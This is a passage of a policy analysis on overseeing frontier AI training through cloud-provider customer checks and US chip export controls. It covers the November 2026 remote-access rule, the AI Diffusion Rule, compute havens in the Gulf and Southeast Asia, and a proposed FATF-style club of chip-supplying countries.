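The other worry is that customers will leave for foreign providers. Both papers argue that a high threshold would exempt almost all customers, and that companies able to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run can handle some paperwork. Heim and colleagues use the high threshold to distinguish their proposal from a broader US one to identify all foreign cloud customers, which a presidential advisory committee had criticised as ineffective against cyberattacks and bad for competitiveness. They concede that oversight may still make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, particularly to foreign governments.

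In November 2026 the US government went further than customer checks and restricted what Chinese companies can rent. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has since counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm expects that Chinese developers may move their training back to China, much as Egan and Heim predicted would happen under a ban. Because the $12.58 billion reflects the cost of turning customers away, it is weak evidence of what identity checks would cost.

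### US law up to December 2026

President Biden's 2023 order contained the beginnings of such a scheme. Besides the reports on large training runs, it required owners to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that threshold takes about 101,000 H100s, so the 38,200 in the example would not have had to be reported.

The order also told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large models. In January 2024, Commerce proposed rules requiring American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The government could have made providers cut off foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity. But as Heim and colleagues point out, it had no explicit power to make providers stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later, and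 the customer checks did not apply to Americans.

Commerce had not finalised the proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Trump had signed an order in January 2021 that also called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and it offered another legal basis for the proposal.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, including domestic ones, buying enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Operators would also have had to keep records and be able to shut down the customer's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it regulated models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The state's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, places its safety duties on developers and does not require cloud providers to check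 their customers.

US policymakers turned their attention to China. The Commerce Department had said in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export. Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote access. It had passed the House by mid-November 2026 but was not yet law (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). A weaker bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce (IANS, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026). Banks' behavior when reporting was compulsory but unenforced gives little reason for confidence in a voluntary system.

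The administration acted before Congress, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. ABC News reports that overseas data centres with customers from these countries must identify their end users, so the rule includes a narrow form of KYC.

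The rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Some coverage is less careful and describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. The restriction attaches to the chips and what the data centre does with them, so it continues to apply after the sale. An operator who later switches to serving restricted customers above the limit also needs a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

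The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, counted across linked data centres. At 34 percent utilisation, those chips would need more than twelve years to perform 10^26 operations. This is much stricter than Egan and Heim's proposal, which would require licences only for compute at the frontier and only for organisations on the Entity List, the US government's export blacklist.

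The rule's customer checks do not constrain developers from unrestricted countries. A company based in San Francisco or Paris, with no parent in a restricted country, could rent 40,000 chips in a country with no AI law, and the rule would not require the operator to ask what the company was training.

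## Making access to chips conditional on a host country's oversight

Heim and colleagues concede that customer checks in one country alone could push the riskiest projects to places with lighter rules, and that some states may try to attract them. The strict country might then supervise mainly the more careful developers, who stay.

To prevent compute havens, Heim and colleagues propose a common international standard, backed if necessary by a threat to withhold chips. Their case that havens can be prevented depends heavily on that threat, since a government that wants to host one may have little other reason to cooperate.

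### A model from banking

An institution would need to maintain the standard, and both papers on customer checks suggest copying the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. According to Egan and Heim, the FATF issues 40 recommendations, including customer checks, which its members write into their own laws. It also publishes lists of countries that fall short, and calls on members to scrutinise customers from those countries more closely or take other countermeasures. In August 2023 its high-risk list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The pressure to comply comes from members' banks, especially American ones, because a country that ignores the standards risks losing easy access to the US banking system.

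An equivalent body for compute would share information about risky customers and align national rules. Egan and Heim advise the US government to try diplomacy first, starting with countries that have many data centres. As a concession on privacy, Heim and colleagues suggest letting a cloud provider report a customer to the customer's own government instead of the US government, provided the two governments exchange some of the information. Allies have reason to want this, because the European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

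The analogy with controls on terrorist financing is weaker than it looks because, as Heim and colleagues note, most governments want to stop terrorists from moving money, but many don't regard training frontier AI models as a danger. Even close allies disagreed in 2023, when Japan considered further AI regulation unnecessary and Britain wanted light regulation. Several countries, including India, Japan and Britain, were also exploring ways to expand their own computing capacity, which could make them less interested in common rules.

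Cutting off access to chips also takes longer to hurt than cutting off access to dollars. A bank needs dollars every day, so it suffers at once, while a data centre that loses access to new chips still has its old ones.

### A host that refuses

Under what Heim and colleagues call a "club approach", the United States and its allies would supply advanced chips only to countries that adopt the agreed oversight. A country could refuse to join after it had already lawfully bought 100,000 H100s.

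B loses future shipments. If its chips could complete a frontier training run in 90 days when shipments stopped, and frontier runs keep doubling in size every six months, the same chips would need 360 days for a frontier run one year later and almost four years for one a year after that. No serious frontier developer would train there. B would also lose the new chips its own companies need for running models, a use unrelated to the haven. For most governments, that would be a lot to give up for the business of a few foreign developers, which is the best reason to think the threat would work.

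But B keeps the 100,000 chips. At 34 percent utilisation, they can perform 10^26 operations in about 34 days. They can keep doing this until they wear out, and better algorithms will get more from each run. The club can therefore keep B away from the frontier, but B can still host runs that country A's law was meant to catch.

The US government could try to control the installed chips by law. Its November 2026 rule on remote access already covers some changes in how a data centre uses its chips after the sale. But American officials can't enter a data centre in B and shut it down. According to Morrison Foerster, operators that already serve restricted customers and fail to get a licence in time will "face future export restrictions". That penalty, too, applies to future chips. A club would do better to settle the oversight before the first large shipment and then deliver the chips in batches.

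If China could offer B enough chips, B would lose only the difference in quality and any customers who don't want to adapt their software. Chinese chipmakers can barely supply their own market at present, so the threat to withhold chips is still strong. It will weaken if they catch up, and B might decide to wait for that.

Heim and colleagues accept that the club depends on the United States and its partners keeping their lead in chips. They also warn that the club could significantly damage the US semiconductor industry and American technological leadership, and they call for more analysis of these risks. The two problems are connected because every country the club turns away is a potential customer for a rival chipmaker, and the revenue would help the rival improve.

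### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government came closest to a club in the last days of the Biden administration. On 13 January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide conditions for buying advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* summarises its three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies faced few restrictions, a group of countries that included China could buy nothing, and everyone else was subject to limits. In this middle tier the limits rose with the assurances that a buyer or its government gave. At 34 percent utilisation, they would have allowed the following:

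| Limit in the middle tier | H100s | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, without a licence | 1,700 | 5.5 years |
| All unapproved buyers in a country | 50,000 | 69 days |
| The same, if the government signs an agreement with the US | 100,000 | 34 days |
| One operator approved as a "national validated end user" | 320,000 | 11 days |

So even a country that had promised nothing could have hosted a run of 10^26 operations, if one operator had gathered most of the country's quota in a single cluster. The rule would have kept such a country well behind the frontier, but it wouldn't have prevented it from becoming a haven for runs of the size President Biden's order covered.

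The largest allowance came through the validated end-user programme, under which the US government approves a data-centre operator in advance so that suppliers don't need a licence for each shipment. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule split the programme in two, partly because one company may own a data centre while another guards it and a third uses the chips. The change sensibly reflects how the cloud business works, and a scheme for overseeing training would have to deal with the same division of responsibility.

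In practice, the rule emphasized security more than the safety of AI models. Approved operators had to meet strict security requirements, and BIS's official summary, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, justifies the controls on national security and foreign policy grounds. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does mention safety in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, which describes the rule as rewarding destinations that accept "certain safety and security mitigations". But the tiers reflected how far Washington trusted each country with the chips, and a trusted ally could have let anyone train any model. Japan was in the top tier, although its government had seen no need for more AI regulation.

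The rule was never really tested, so it is unknown whether a reluctant country would have changed its laws to get more chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and that the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would not enforce it. Industry and American allies and partners had protested against the rule. The government formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026.

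### Later conditions on chips

Since then the US government has attached various conditions to chip exports. When President Trump agreed to H200 sales to China in December 2025, he limited them to approved customers and required 25 percent of the proceeds to go to the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The rule that followed in January requires the final recipient to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" against unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). This is a working precedent for part of the GovAI proposal because it makes customer checks a condition of getting chips. However, the checks are meant to keep out prohibited users and don't restrict what an authorised customer may train.

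In March 2026 officials were debating a broader system. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that a draft would make exports of 200,000 chips or more depend on the foreign country investing in American data centres or giving security guarantees. The draft shows how easily a condition on access can become a demand for investment instead of oversight, since a country could have qualified by funding American data centres without supervising any training runs at home.

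The Gulf states have done well under this approach. On 10 July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licences for AI chips bound for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and for approved companies there (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Reuters). The companies include the Emirati firm G42 and American ones such as Amazon and xAI, so xAI, a frontier developer, can send chips to the UAE without a licence. The Commerce Department gave ordinary reasons for favouring an ally, citing the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there, which the department valued at more than $1 trillion.

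Saudi Arabia's state-owned company Humain announced 84 megawatts of new Nvidia computing capacity in October 2026, including 50 megawatts for an American customer it didn't name (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). If all 50 megawatts went to H100 servers, they would power about 39,000 chips, slightly more than a three-month training run of 10^26 operations needs. The customer may only want to run finished models, and there is no sign that it is avoiding any rule, but a lawful relocation would look the same from outside.

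The Gulf's dependence on American chips should give Washington plenty of leverage. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, says the region has bet heavily on Nvidia. The US government has so far used that leverage for purposes other than getting host countries to oversee how the chips are used.

The November 2026 rule tightened the controls again, for the same purposes as before. BIS (2026), the US export control agency, said it was meant to protect national security and stop circumvention through data centres in third countries. The rule restricts rentals to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on to China. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the transaction. An American developer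 moving abroad to avoid an American safety law could therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company could.

Even this rule arrived late. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) relays an Axios report that the Commerce Department delayed action for a year because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick worried about trade tensions with China, even though Trump had approved it three times. If trade concerns can delay a measure against the United States' main rival, they could also delay a threat against a friendly country that hosts AI data centres.

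### Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, a prominent example of developers moving frontier training abroad. The article, which the Irish Times republished (*China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, 2025), relies on two people with direct knowledge of the matter. Offshore training had risen steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Neither company responded to the Financial Times, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report (*China’s tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips*, 2025).

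The arrangement was probably lawful at the time. Since November 2023, suppliers had needed a licence to provide advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, as the US government confirmed in May 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, 2026). So the Chinese companies typically rented capacity in data centres owned and operated by non-Chinese firms. US export controls did not then prohibit renting, and the Diffusion Rule, which would have closed this gap, was no longer in force. Morrison Foerster calls the November 2026 rule's assertions about the legality of such past arrangements "contestable", so the question may still reach a court.

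These companies moved training abroad to use chips they couldn't buy at home. Nothing in the report suggests that they were escaping a safety rule, so the episode is poor evidence about how developers would react to one. It is better evidence about how hard it is to move, because within about seven months of the H20 restrictions, large developers had shifted training to countries that already had the chips, without building their own data centres.

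Some AI training did stay in China. DeepSeek stayed because it had stockpiled a large number of Nvidia chips before the bans and was working closely with Huawei. Chinese law also bars companies from taking private data out of the country, so they had to customise models on local clients' data in China. A strict country could keep some of its developers with a similar restriction, though it would do little to keep the training of models that rely mostly on public text.

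### Would a safety law drive developers away?

The GovAI papers document no relocations and do not estimate what moving would cost. One reason for the lack of evidence is that there have been few strict rules. President Biden's reporting requirement gave companies little reason to move, and California's SB 1047 never took effect.

Renting the chips for a 10^26 training run costs roughly $520 million, so a developer would pay an extra $52 million to train abroad if the foreign provider charged 10 percent more. Paperwork and identity checks should cost far less than that, so they are unlikely to drive developers away. But a safety review that left the rented chips idle for a month would waste about $170 million, as much as a foreign premium of 33 percent. A government that wants to keep its developers should therefore finish its review before the rental begins. A law that prohibited the run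 altogether would give the developer a much stronger reason to leave, putting it in a position similar to Alibaba's.

Developers who move a training run abroad must also still follow rules that apply to the finished product. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models placed on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Since most developers want customers in rich countries, such laws make compute havens less useful even without chip controls. But they don't address models that are dangerous before release, used only internally, or stolen. A government needs some control over the training itself to address those risks.

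Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggested that uncertainty about US policy could give Gulf technology companies an advantage. Heim and colleagues expected this kind of competition among potential hosts when they mentioned Ireland.

### Who sets the conditions

The club approach gives most of the power to the countries that control chips, especially the United States. The March 2026 draft would have required American permission for almost all exports of AI chips, and Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) points out that this would have given Washington broad control over whether other countries could build AI data centres. A country with no chip industry would have to accept rules it had little part in writing, and might reasonably suspect that those rules served American companies or intelligence.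 Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 case in which the US government used its surveillance powers to access at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

This objection is partly about fairness, but it is also practical, because governments that see the rules as an American imposition will enforce them half-heartedly and look for other suppliers. An institution in which the host countries had a vote would help, especially if its rules also bound the United States. At the moment, the rules would require something of host countries that the United States doesn't do itself, since no federal law requires cloud providers to check American customers who train frontier models.

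The imbalance also makes the threat of withholding chips hard to use against the country that has the most of them. If Europe regulated frontier training strictly and developers moved to the United States, Europe would have to persuade Washington by other means. The Netherlands and Taiwan control chokepoints through ASML and TSMC, but to use them they would have to cut off an ally they both rely on for defence.
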